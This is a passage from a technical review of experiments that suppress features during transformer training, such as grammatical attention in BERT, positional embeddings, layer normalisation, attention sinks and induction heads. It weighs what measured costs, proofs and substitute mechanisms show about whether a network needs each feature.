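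The brief suppression gave a small but statistically significant improvement in loss at 100,000 steps that had disappeared by 300,000, so it sped up training without producing a better model. The early improvement also shows that the ordinary model was still some way above its lowest possible loss at 100,000 steps, so any harm from suppression measured at that point is a difference between two partly trained networks.

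### When the penalty stops

In ordinary training, BERT acquires grammatical attention suddenly. The attachment score jumps, and the loss falls steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Chen and colleagues call the jump the structure onset. The BLiMP score starts to rise sharply just after it, at what they call the capabilities onset.

The suppressed model's loss has a different early drop, at around 6,000 steps, and the model is briefly better than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies on words from a wide stretch of text, regardless of grammar. As evidence, they report that on passages of different lengths with one word hidden, the suppressed model improved first on the longest passages and only later on shorter ones. Its attention was also less concentrated on nearby words.

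They then trained a series of models that differed only in when the penalty stopped. When it stopped after about 3,000 steps, the jump in the attachment score came earlier and was larger than in ordinary training. With longer suppression, the jump came later and got smaller, until there was no clear jump.

Model quality did not decline steadily along with it. Models whose penalty stopped at around 6,000 steps, during the transition to the alternative strategy, were the worst on every measure and on every group of BLiMP tests except ellipsis. Models whose penalty stopped later never developed the usual structure, yet they performed better. Longer suppression left less time to train without the penalty, but that doesn't explain the pattern, which also appeared when Chen and colleagues tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after its penalty stopped.

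So after long suppression, the models didn't reach the better solution even though the penalty no longer discouraged it. The models suppressed throughout went through the same early transition. Some of their 0.25 rise in loss might therefore come from the path training took rather than from a lack of good solutions without grammatical attention. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

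In biology, a critical period is a time when an animal must learn something or never learn it properly. Earlier researchers had found similar periods in neural networks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition to the alternative strategy ends one for grammatical attention. But they also note that a briefly suppressed model learns the structure as soon as the penalty allows, and that the advantage of brief suppression doesn't last. They infer that the period ends because the jump didn't appear after long suppression, but they tracked this for at most about 100,000 steps.

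### Is "necessary" the right word?

The results better support the claim that, with this architecture and training procedure, BERT learned much less grammar when training discouraged attention along grammatical links. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the suppressed models still scored well above chance on BLiMP. They also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

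Even the weaker claim has a rival explanation. Grammatically linked words are often close together, as *ugly* and *nests* are, so penalising attention between them partly penalises attention to nearby words. The suppressed model did attend less to nearby words, and many grammar tests depend on them. A model with poor access to those words would do badly even if it did not need grammatical structure. A control that penalised attention between unrelated words the same distance apart would help to settle this, but none of the paper's experiments includes one.

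Chen and colleagues accept that their penalty may have affected something closely related to grammatical attention. They reply that the penalty targets grammatical links specifically, and that the BLiMP score always rises after the structure onset, even when they move that onset earlier or later. This timing is good evidence that the onset and the rise in score are connected. But access to nearby words could still be the real cause, because a penalty that delays grammatical attention would probably delay that access too.

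Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, come closest to testing a comparison penalty. They trained small two-layer versions of GPT-2, some with a similar penalty on grammatical attention and others with a penalty on the attention that induction heads use for copying. The grammar penalty lowered both the attachment and BLiMP scores, so the basic finding holds in a different kind of language model. The copying penalty lowered the models' ability to learn from earlier text, so each penalty damaged the ability that researchers had linked to its target.

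Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well language models predict human reading times. People tend to read less predictable words more slowly, so a model's probabilities can help predict those times. During training, the predictions improve up to a point and then often get worse, even though the loss keeps falling. The grammar penalty tended to improve these predictions, at both strengths tested and in all four collections of reading data, although suppressing the same feature made the model worse at another task. The copying penalty had mixed effects.

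They also deleted heads from finished models, one at a time, and checked whether the heads that followed grammar or copied text had a special effect on the fit to reading times. None of the 200 correlations across models, checkpoints and datasets remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### Grammar heads in finished models

Chen and colleagues always suppressed grammatical attention first and allowed it later. To test whether BERT still needs this attention once it has learned grammar, they would have had to let the attention develop normally and then penalize it. Ranadive and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on class-selective neurons, and the results led them to call those neurons vestigial.

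Some evidence from fully trained models suggests that individual grammar heads matter less than their behaviour implies. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that reliably attend from a verb to its subject. They used sentences such as "The flower by the bed is ...", where *blooming* suits the flower and *made* suits the bed, and forced all four heads to attend only to *bed*. If these heads determine what the model treats as the subject, it should then assign a higher probability to *made* than to *blooming*.

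The model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. On a scale where 1 means the model chooses as if the flower were the only noun and 0 as if the bed were, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. A score below 0.5 would have meant the model had switched subjects. Timkey and Linzen ran the same test on random sets of four other heads. When they looked only at the two candidate words, the grammar heads did not have a significantly larger effect than the random ones. When they looked at the probabilities of all possible next words, the grammar heads did have a larger effect, though only just.

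They suggest that other parts of the network may carry the same information, or that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training and be left over from then. They couldn't test the second idea because no intermediate versions of GPT-2 are public.

The Pythia models do have public checkpoints, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed how these models learn to match a verb to its subject in phrases like "The keys to the cabinet are". The larger model got 99.0% of test pairs right after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and 94.8% at the end. Its performance changed little over that period, even though the parts responsible for it changed a lot. Two heads carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a third head did so later. By the end, 18 neurons and one head carried most of the signal.

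Deleting one of the two early heads could therefore do serious damage at one checkpoint and very little at another. The model needed some head to carry the information, but not always the same one. The penalty Chen and colleagues used suits this situation because it acts on whichever head follows a link most strongly.

Finished models make some use of such heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the output of three heads in Pythia-1B improved or maintained its accuracy on sentences with a displaced phrase, as in "What did she buy?", where *what* is the object of *buy*. The same change also improved results on a separate test of grammatical reasoning. This doesn't show that the model would fail without those heads.

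### Positional embeddings, needed mainly to learn

Researchers have tested late removal on two other parts of language models, though not on grammar heads. Both parts are built into the architecture, so researchers can remove them directly, without using a training penalty.

The clearest case is the *positional embedding*, which encodes each word's position in the text. The common rotary version rotates the vectors used to compute attention by an angle that depends on position, so the attention between two words depends partly on the distance between them. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues trained a model with about half a billion parameters for 16,000 steps and removed these embeddings at different times. The table gives perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) and the equivalent difference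 in loss.

| Positional embeddings | Final perplexity | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kept throughout | 21.72 | 0 |
| Removed after 14,000 steps | 21.73 | 0.0005 |
| Removed after 8,000 steps | 22.42 | 0.03 |
| Never used | 23.77 | 0.09 |

Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that doing without positional embeddings costs 0.09. But the second row is also a network without them, and it does almost exactly as well as the ordinary one. Nearly all of the 0.09 was therefore a cost of learning without the embeddings, not of running without them. (The last 2,000 steps after the late removal used a higher peak learning rate than the main run, so the runs differ in slightly more than their use of embeddings.)

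The finished network still uses word order. Each word in these models can attend only to itself and earlier words, which provides some information about position. Gelberg and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the first attention layer can recover exact positions from this restriction alone. The network can therefore do without the embedding because the same information is available in another form.

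Gelberg and colleagues also explain why learning is slow without positional embeddings. Suppose every word in the input is the same. Without positional embeddings, every position holds an identical vector. Attention averages these vectors, so its output is the same whatever the attention weights are, and the gradient for those weights is exactly zero. Real text is more varied, but at the start of training the vectors for different words are small, random and nearly alike. Gelberg and colleagues prove that the gradients towards position-dependent attention are then also small, at most proportional to the initial differences between the vectors. Rotary embeddings make attention depend on position from the first training step.

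*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports that applying rotary embeddings to as little as 10% of the dimensions can work as well as applying them to all dimensions, depending on the model and the length of the text. Applying them to fewer dimensions, or to none, slowed training and could cause sudden jumps in the loss.

Late removal also worked on models that other groups had already trained. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, had been trained on 600 billion tokens. After Gelberg and colleagues removed its positional embeddings, it recovered over 95% of its performance within 5 billion more tokens of training. With longer retraining, it averaged 53.4 over six benchmarks, up from 53.1. This comparison is less clean than the first because the modified model had received extra training. Removal also improved retrieval from longer texts. In texts twice as long as those used in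 training, the modified model found a hidden piece of information 75% of the time, while the unmodified model never did.

The network still has to adapt when the embeddings are removed late in training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes the training of a 120-billion-parameter model, recommends removing them before the final phase, because the learning rate in that phase is too low for the network to change much.

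### Layer normalisation, at a small and lasting cost

*Layer normalisation* rescales each word's activations by their own standard deviation before the next layer uses them. Nearly all large language models use it to keep training stable. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing each word's standard deviation with a fixed average. Removing all the normalisation steps at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they removed them one at a time and fine-tuned the model in between, for 300 to 800 training steps in total.

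As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps with normalisation left in place. These are the losses on web text:

| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned, with normalisation | Fine-tuned, without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing normalisation made the models worse by between 0.014 and 0.067 relative to the control. Every model still seems to have improved on its original, but the control shows that this improvement came from fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap with the control. Normalisation therefore contributes slightly to the finished model, whereas removing positional embeddings late did almost no harm.

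Other parts of the network may have taken over some of the normalisation step's function. To keep the process stable, Baroni and colleagues added a penalty that pushed all words' activations towards the same standard deviation. A network that learns to keep its activations at a steady scale has less need for a separate step to rescale them. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports losses in the same range with a method that keeps the final normalisation step so that the overall scale of the output stays steady.

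Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling. Average loss on web text supports that, but their other measurements show problems that this average misses. The models without normalisation were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, a few neurons that adjust the model's certainty no longer had any effect, because they work through the final normalisation step. GPT-2 XL's average loss on the Pile, a more varied collection of text, rose from 2.44 to 130. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so nearly all of the increase in the average came from a tiny number of passages where the model made extremely confident wrong predictions. When Baroni and colleagues left out passages containing tokens that never appear in the web text used for fine-tuning, the increase was only 0.025.

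## What does a proof or a substitute mechanism add to a measured cost?

A penalty experiment measures how much worse one training procedure does without a feature. It doesn't show that every network of that design would lose as much, or what the feature was for. A mathematical proof can cover every network of a given design, though so far only for very simple designs. To learn what a feature is for, researchers can provide its suspected function another way and see whether the feature fades. Researchers have used both methods to study the *attention sink*, a pattern in which many attention heads put most of their weight on one uninformative token, usually the first in the text.

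### Why heads attend to a token they don't need

An attention head gives every token it can see a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The head's output is an average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by positive attention weights that sum to one. So even when nothing in the text is relevant, the head has to average something. It can still output almost nothing if nearly all the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token can receive the most attention in as many as 98% of a language model's heads.

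In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a small network in which the attention head had to add nothing at some positions and make a change at others. Positions that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to the first token, and the others gave it 1.2%. The first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens.

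Deleting this sink can look harmless or damaging, depending on which part is deleted. Setting its value vector to zero left the network's error at 0.019, because the vector was already almost zero. Blocking attention to the sink forced the attention weight onto ordinary tokens and raised the error to 0.144.

### A proof that covers every setting of the weights

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks force a softmax network to form a sink. The proof uses an artificial task in which each token is a list of numbers. Three of the numbers mark the token as the first token, a trigger or an ordinary token, and the rest are random content, except that the first token has no content. Every sequence contains one trigger. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the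 first token. At every other position it must output zero. The task imitates the behavior of heads in real models, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

The main theorem covers a single layer of softmax attention. A network's error here is the largest error it makes on any possible input. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an $\eta > 0$ such that every network with error below $\eta$ gives the first token a weight of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every non-trigger position, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the sequences.

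The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a network with almost no error often gives substantial weight to an ordinary token $z$ at a position where the output must be zero. Removing tokens from a sequence can only raise the softmax weights of those that remain, and the output must also be zero in the shorter sequences. Comparing the shortest sequences shows that other tokens aren't cancelling $z$'s contribution, so $z$ must contribute almost nothing by itself. Since its weight isn't small, its value vector must be close to zero.

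The proof then uses a sequence of three tokens: the first token, $z$ and a trigger $t$. The correct output is $(z + t)/2$. The first token and $z$ both have value vectors near zero, so the network's output lies close to a line through the trigger's value vector, whatever $z$ is. If we replace $z$ with another token $z'$ whose value vector is also near zero, the correct output moves by $(z' - z)/2$. Ran-Milo shows that one can choose $z$ and $z'$ so that this movement points away from the line. The network's output can't match this movement, so the error can't be small after all.

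The theorem's contrapositive gives a lower bound on the error that results from suppressing the sink. Any single-layer softmax network without a strong sink has an error of at least $\eta$, regardless of its weights or how it was trained. This is the strongest meaning "load-bearing" can have.

The theorem doesn't specify how large $\eta$ is, but a simple design puts an upper limit on the error that weakening the sink must cause. In this design, the head outputs the plain average at the trigger, and elsewhere it gives the ordinary tokens a total weight of $\varepsilon$, spread evenly. Its error at those other positions is $\varepsilon$ times the length of the ordinary tokens' average, so the sink's weight can fall from 1 to 0.9 with an error of at most a tenth of that length.

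### How far the proof reaches

Ran-Milo proves a weaker result for networks with several layers. With high probability, at least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions, but the theorem doesn't identify the layer. In a trained network with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no attention, while other heads had clear sinks. Penalizing one head's sink could therefore leave performance unchanged even where the network needs a sink in some head.

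The theorem also measures error differently from ordinary training. Training minimises a language model's average loss, so a model without a sink could make large errors on rare inputs with little effect on that average.

The layers in the proof contain only attention. A real transformer also has MLP layers, which could in principle detect a non-trigger position and cancel the head's output there, so the theorem doesn't automatically carry over to full transformers. Still, the theorem makes it much more plausible that full transformers need a sink than a measured cost alone would.

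### The same task without a sink

Ran-Milo also shows that a small change to the architecture removes the need for a sink. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens so far, not counting the first, so its weights don't have to sum to one. Suppose the trigger's score is 1 for itself and every earlier token except the first, and all other scores are 0. If the trigger is in fifth place, four tokens each receive a weight of 1/4, which gives exactly the right average. At every other position the weights and the output are all zero, so the network has no error and no sink.

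The training results matched the construction. Softmax networks developed sinks with a weight close to 1, while ReLU networks reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on the first token. Whether the sink is necessary therefore depends on the architecture. A strong enough penalty on first-token attention must hurt performance in the single-layer softmax network, but it can leave the ReLU version's performance unchanged. Ran-Milo predicts that in softmax models such a penalty would either interfere with outputting zero or move the sink to another position, head or layer, but did not test this.

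Attention sinks also depend on the training objective. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares two ways of training the same eight-layer softmax network. When the loss covered every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention. When it covered only the position holding the answer, the first token received 4.9%, and the network recalled the answer about as often (33.3% against 32.0%). *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) reports almost no sinks in a copying task when the loss ignored the unpredictable tokens, for which a network can do no better than give a constant answer. Both results fit the idea that sinks help a head do nothing, since sinks became rare when the loss stopped rewarding doing nothing.

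But need doesn't explain all the variation. Under the loss that covered every position, the first token received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention in three runs that differed only in their random seeds. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that more heads developed a sink with moderate weight decay, which penalizes large weights, although sinks also appeared without it.

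### Gated attention removes sinks from language models

*Gated attention* multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. A gate near zero switches the head off, whichever tokens it attends to. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared gated attention with ordinary attention and with their own method, force-sink masking, in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* Force-sink masking makes sinks form earlier. It reserves 16 channels of the residual stream for the first token and sets them to zero for all others, so later layers can easily recognise the first token. The models had about 1.4 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues enlarged the ungated ones to make up for the extra weights in the gates. The table shows the share of heads that put more than 30% of their attention on the first token, and the average score over a set of language benchmarks.

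| Model | Sink heads, 20 billion tokens | Score | Sink heads, 100 billion tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54% | 52.3 | 86% | 61.6 |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6 | 2% | 61.6 |
| Force-sink masking | 71% | 54.6 | 93% | 61.1 |

After 20 billion tokens, the model with almost no sinks and the one with the most sinks performed equally well, and both beat the ordinary model. After 100 billion tokens, all three were within half a point of each other, a difference that means little because each result comes from a single seed. The averages don't support Peng and colleagues' claim that their methods still consistently beat the ordinary model at this stage.

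A plausible explanation is that the models need a way to switch attention heads off, and a sink is one way to do this. The gate provides a switch from the start, and masking helps the model build one sooner. An ordinary model takes longer to form its sinks, so it lags at first and then catches up. The benchmark results can't confirm this explanation, but they are evidence against the claim that good language models need sinks regardless of architecture.

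*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since it reports that removing sinks completely made language models worse, while weakening them moderately made them better. But the sinks were altered in finished models without retraining, and those models had no gates to take over the sinks' role.

Models also differ in how they produce sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to several components and notes that other models have sinks without one or another of them. Penalizing any one of these components would therefore test only one way of producing a sink, not the sink itself.

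### Penalties on massive activations

The direct experiment would be to pretrain a language model with a penalty on first-token attention, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest penalties act on related features. For example, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) penalises uneven use of the heads, and Su and colleagues report that this improved models with ordinary attention, with learned sinks and with gates.

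Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, penalised *massive activations*, a few extremely large values that usually accompany sinks. Their penalty is the average over all layers of

$$\left(\frac{|A|}{\tau}\right)^4,$$

where $A$ is an activation and $\tau$ is 3. An activation of 1.5 adds only 0.06 to the sum before averaging, while one of 30 adds 10,000, so the penalty leaves ordinary activations almost alone.

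| Model | Largest activation, ordinary | With penalty | Performance, ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 823 | 17 | Perplexity 20.04 | Perplexity 18.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 32,889 | 19 | Perplexity 13.84 | Perplexity 12.39 |
| ViT-B, an image classifier | 1,579 | 38 | Accuracy 81.3% | Accuracy 81.3% |

Suppressing massive activations did not harm these models, and the language models improved. The smaller GPT-2's loss fell by 0.07. But Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which setting the extreme activations, about 0.1% of the total, to zero raised a finished model's perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Together, the two results make massive activations a clear example of a replaceable feature.

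Peng and colleagues found that force-sink masking produced more sinks than ordinary training but much smaller activations. Since sinks can increase while massive activations shrink, showing that massive activations are replaceable, or that penalizing them does little harm to the model, doesn't show the same for sinks.

### Supplying the function by another route

Gated attention is an example of a *substitute test*. Researchers guess what a feature does, give the network another way to do it, and check whether the feature fades. If it fades, they have evidence about its function that a penalty alone can't provide. Because the test doesn't penalise the feature directly, it also avoids some of the damage that a badly aimed penalty can do.

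The simplest substitute for a sink is an extra term in the softmax denominator. Suppose a head gives each of ten tokens a score of −5. Ordinary softmax assigns each token a weight of 0.1. With 1 added to the denominator, the weights sum to 0.06, and no token receives the rest. Su and colleagues report that this change reduced first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%. *Softpick* (2025) proposes another attention function whose weights needn't sum to one. It cites earlier work in which sinks shrank without normalisation and returned when researchers restored it.

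Learned substitutes give less consistent results. Su and colleagues describe experiments in which the sink moved entirely from the first token to a learned bias. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learned sink absorbed most of the excess attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. These mixed results don't refute the guess about the sink's function, because training would not favor the learned sink if both switched off a head equally well.

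Fesser and colleagues show how a penalty can break such a tie. They argue that some sinks in image transformers broadcast information instead of switching heads off. In these sinks, many positions attend to the same token because they all need the information it contains. They trained a small network to copy information from one token to every position, and gave it a separate pathway that could do this without attention. Their penalty measured how much of the attention layer's output was common to all positions.

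| Network | Error without penalty | Attention on the source token | Error with penalty | Attention on the source token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.309 | 69% | Not run | Not run |
| With separate pathway | 0.310 | 70% | 0.365 | 0.8% |

The pathway alone changed almost nothing. With the penalty, the broadcasting moved to the pathway. Removing the second layer's attention output then did no harm, while removing its pathway raised the error to 1.65. The error also rose by 0.055 under the penalty, but it barely changed in another version of the experiment.

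The missing cell, a penalty without the pathway, would have made the result much more informative. Let $L_{00}$ be the loss with neither the penalty nor the substitute, $L_{10}$ with the penalty only, $L_{01}$ with the substitute only and $L_{11}$ with both. Then

$$(L_{10} - L_{00}) - (L_{11} - L_{01})$$

is the part of the penalty's cost that the substitute removes. If a penalty costs 0.25 alone and 0.05 when the substitute is available, 0.20 of the cost probably comes from losing the function that the substitute restores. The remaining 0.05 could come from damage to something else, from other functions of the feature, or from an imperfect substitute.

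Even this comparison can't rule out that the feature is a by-product, like an engine's heat, because the substitute replaces the whole mechanism, including its side effects. The evidence is better for attention sinks because Ran-Milo's proof concerns the attention weights, and blocking attention to the sink damaged Fesser and colleagues' small network.

Substitutes can also change other features. In a larger image transformer, gating reduced sinks that switch heads off from 0.25 per image to zero, but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding the pathway and the penalty reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53, and accuracy on ImageNet was about the same as the ordinary network's (60.6% against 60.2%). With the pathway and penalty but no gating, accuracy was 54.9%. Each result comes from a single run, and the penalised networks started from different settings, so the 5-point loss may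 not come from the penalty. The drop from 0.25 to zero depends on how Fesser and colleagues count sinks, since the ordinary network had almost none of this kind under their strictest definition.

### When the substitute copies words or labels concepts

Two other experiments used substitutes for features that carry information. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added an explicit copying head at the output of a language model. The head points to an earlier token and raises the probability that the same token comes next. Ordinary models use induction heads for this kind of copying, so fewer induction heads should form if the new head does it instead.

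Godey and Artzi counted induction heads in 1.7-billion-parameter models by giving each model a random sequence twice. They called a head an induction head if, during the repeat, it gave on average more than 30% of its attention to the token that had followed the current one the first time. On sequences of 128 tokens including the repeat, models with the copying head had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and were better at predicting the repeated half. So most induction heads in an ordinary model seem to be replaceable once the model has another way to copy, which supports the usual account that these heads do copying.

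Besides letting the model copy, the copying head sends a second training signal back through the network, and most of its benefit disappeared when Godey and Artzi blocked that signal. This change to training might itself have led to fewer induction heads. The experiment also doesn't explain why 4 induction heads remained. They might do something the copying head can't, or they might have formed before the copying head was useful. Penalizing induction heads should harm performance less in these models than in ordinary ones, but Godey and Artzi did not apply such a penalty.

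In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 residual-stream dimensions in Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as labels for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They first wrote the correct labels into these dimensions during fine-tuning, then stopped and added a loss term that trained the model to write the labels itself. Nothing in the loss penalised other representations of the concepts.

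The model came to use the labels. When Ye and Cui asked for a funny story and switched on the labels for dogs, animals and programming, it wrote about a dog learning to code. They then trained probes to detect the concepts from the other 3,056 dimensions:

| Concept | Probe accuracy before, all dimensions | After, without the reserved dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
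| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no label supplied) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Ye and Cui conclude that the model gradually abandoned its own representations because keeping a second copy would waste limited space. But the loss was only partial, and the probe may read less because the information has taken a form it can't detect. The finance control makes general damage from fine-tuning unlikely. However, the training texts were built around the five labelled concepts, not finance, so fine-tuning on them might have changed those concepts more than finance even without labels. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same texts, with no reserved dimensions, would show how much of the 10-point drop the labels caused.

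## Did the penalty remove the feature or only the sign by which it was measured?

A penalty acts on an indirect measure of the function researchers want to study. Because the function can move elsewhere in the network, where the measure doesn't detect it, a small drop in performance may show only that the measured pattern was easy to replace.

A simple case comes from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Language models have a few activation channels with far larger values than the rest, and these make four-bit storage inaccurate. Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with learned limits on its activations. With four-bit activations, it performed about as well as an ordinary model. But it got clearly worse when they stored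 its weights in four bits too, because the extreme values had moved into the weights, where measuring only the activations would miss them. This could happen because a layer multiplies activations by weights, so an activation of 50 and a weight of 0.1 give the same result as an activation of 5 and a weight of 1.

In the ideal case, relocation can only make a cost look too low. Let $C_{\text{sign}}$ be the smallest rise in task loss at which the measured number is near zero, and $C_{\text{function}}$ the smallest rise at which the function is gone. If the best network without the function also has a measured number near zero, it is one of the networks over which $C_{\text{sign}}$ takes its minimum, so

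$$C_{\text{sign}} \le C_{\text{function}}.$$

If performance would fall by 0.40 without the function, but by only 0.01 when the network performs the function another way, an ideal penalty experiment would measure a drop of 0.01. That result is almost no evidence of whether the network needs the function. A large drop is less open to this error. When Chen and colleagues penalised the direct link, BERT might have passed some grammatical information through a third word, but that would have made the fall in grammar scores smaller, so it can't explain the fall.

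### Penalising the attention pattern of induction heads

Induction heads are a good test case because copying is easy to measure separately from the attention that usually produces it. Suppose a text contains the name *Marta Lind* and later *Marta* again. In an early layer, a previous-token head records at *Lind* that the word before it was *Marta*. When the model reaches the second *Marta*, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to *Lind* and raises the probability that *Lind* comes next.

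Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights (*in-context learning*). According to Barez and colleagues, induction heads formed abruptly in the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in-context learning improved sharply over the same period. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might underlie in-context learning in general. Testing this requires a model that learns without them.

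Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first tried a penalty. They measured a head's *prefix-matching score*, the average attention along links like the one from the second *Marta* to *Lind*. The penalty was λ times the average score over all heads:

$$\frac{\lambda}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{PrefixMatching}(l,h),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each.

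In one version, they computed the score on random sequences fed to the model alongside its normal training text. The score fell on those sequences, but the attention pattern and the copying remained intact on natural language. In another version, they computed the score on the training text itself. The score then fell on both natural and random text, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences at both penalty strengths they report.

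The attention maps showed that heads in the penalised models read from a position one step further along, so the second *Marta* would attend to the word after *Lind*. The penalty did not apply to that position. Earlier layers had plausibly already carried the identity of *Lind* forward by one word, since previous-token heads do this kind of copying.

Şahin and colleagues concluded that penalties on attention patterns were unsuitable for their purpose. Their result is still good evidence that the model can replace the usual attention pattern, but it is no evidence that the model can do without copying. Aoyama and Wilcox's copying penalty did lower their models' ability to learn from earlier text, perhaps because a two-layer network has fewer other ways to copy.

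### Resetting the heads

Şahin and colleagues also tried to remove induction heads by resetting a head's weights to random values whenever its prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, then continuing training. The heads came back, and in a model with 160 million parameters, the resets eventually produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training.

The return of the induction heads shows only that ordinary training strongly favours them. It doesn't prove that the model needs them, because the penalty experiment had already shown that copying can work through other attention patterns. The surplus may also be an artefact of the optimiser. Adam, the algorithm that set the size of each weight update, keeps running averages of past gradients, and Şahin and colleagues suspected that these averages pushed the reset heads back towards induction. When they reset the averages too,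 training stalled and the prefix-matching scores of all the heads went up, so this did not cleanly remove induction either.

### Training against copying itself

They had more success when they left the attention alone and changed what the loss rewarded. In their main experiment, they skipped the loss at every token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text. If *Marta Lind* appeared twice, the model's prediction of the second *Lind* didn't count. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss of a one-billion-parameter model.

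The change stops rewarding copying and also discourages it. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the right answer is, by construction, a token that has not yet followed the current one in that text. Any probability the model gives to a copied continuation there is wasted, so training in effect pushes against copying itself, whichever attention pattern produces it.

After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, and the model trained against copying did so 13.3% of the time. A control model that skipped the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the lost training signal didn't cause the drop. The control was trained for only 5,000 steps. By the end of the other two models' training, the gap between them had narrowed somewhat, but accuracy was still 66% lower in the model trained against copying. Only one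 of that model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

The test of in-context learning used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can do well by repeating one from the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran every task again with the right answer kept out of the examples. The stricter version in the table also skipped tokens that completed a merely similar pair, which removed 52.5% of the tokens.

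| Model and test | Ordinary | Trained against copying | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 billion, answer kept out | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| 2.8 billion, standard examples | 23.0% | 25.2% | Not run |
| 2.8 billion, answer kept out | 18.4% | 30.3% | Not run |

Neither test is quite fair, because the standard one favours models that copy and the other puts them at a disadvantage. When a film review is positive and all the examples are labelled "negative", a model that tends to copy will get it wrong. On the sentiment task, the ordinary one-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the answer was missing from the examples, while the score of the model trained against copying rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. The fairest comparison uses tasks whose answers rarely repeat. On four such tasks, which involve word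 forms and meanings, such as plurals and past tenses, the model trained against copying scored 39.8% and the ordinary one 30.3%.

So this kind of in-context learning can develop with much less copying than usual. It also developed at about the same point in training, without the abrupt appearance of induction heads. The evidence doesn't extend to a model with no copying. The stricter version came closer to eliminating copying and did worse on the standard test, but it also lost over half its training signal and had no random control of its own.

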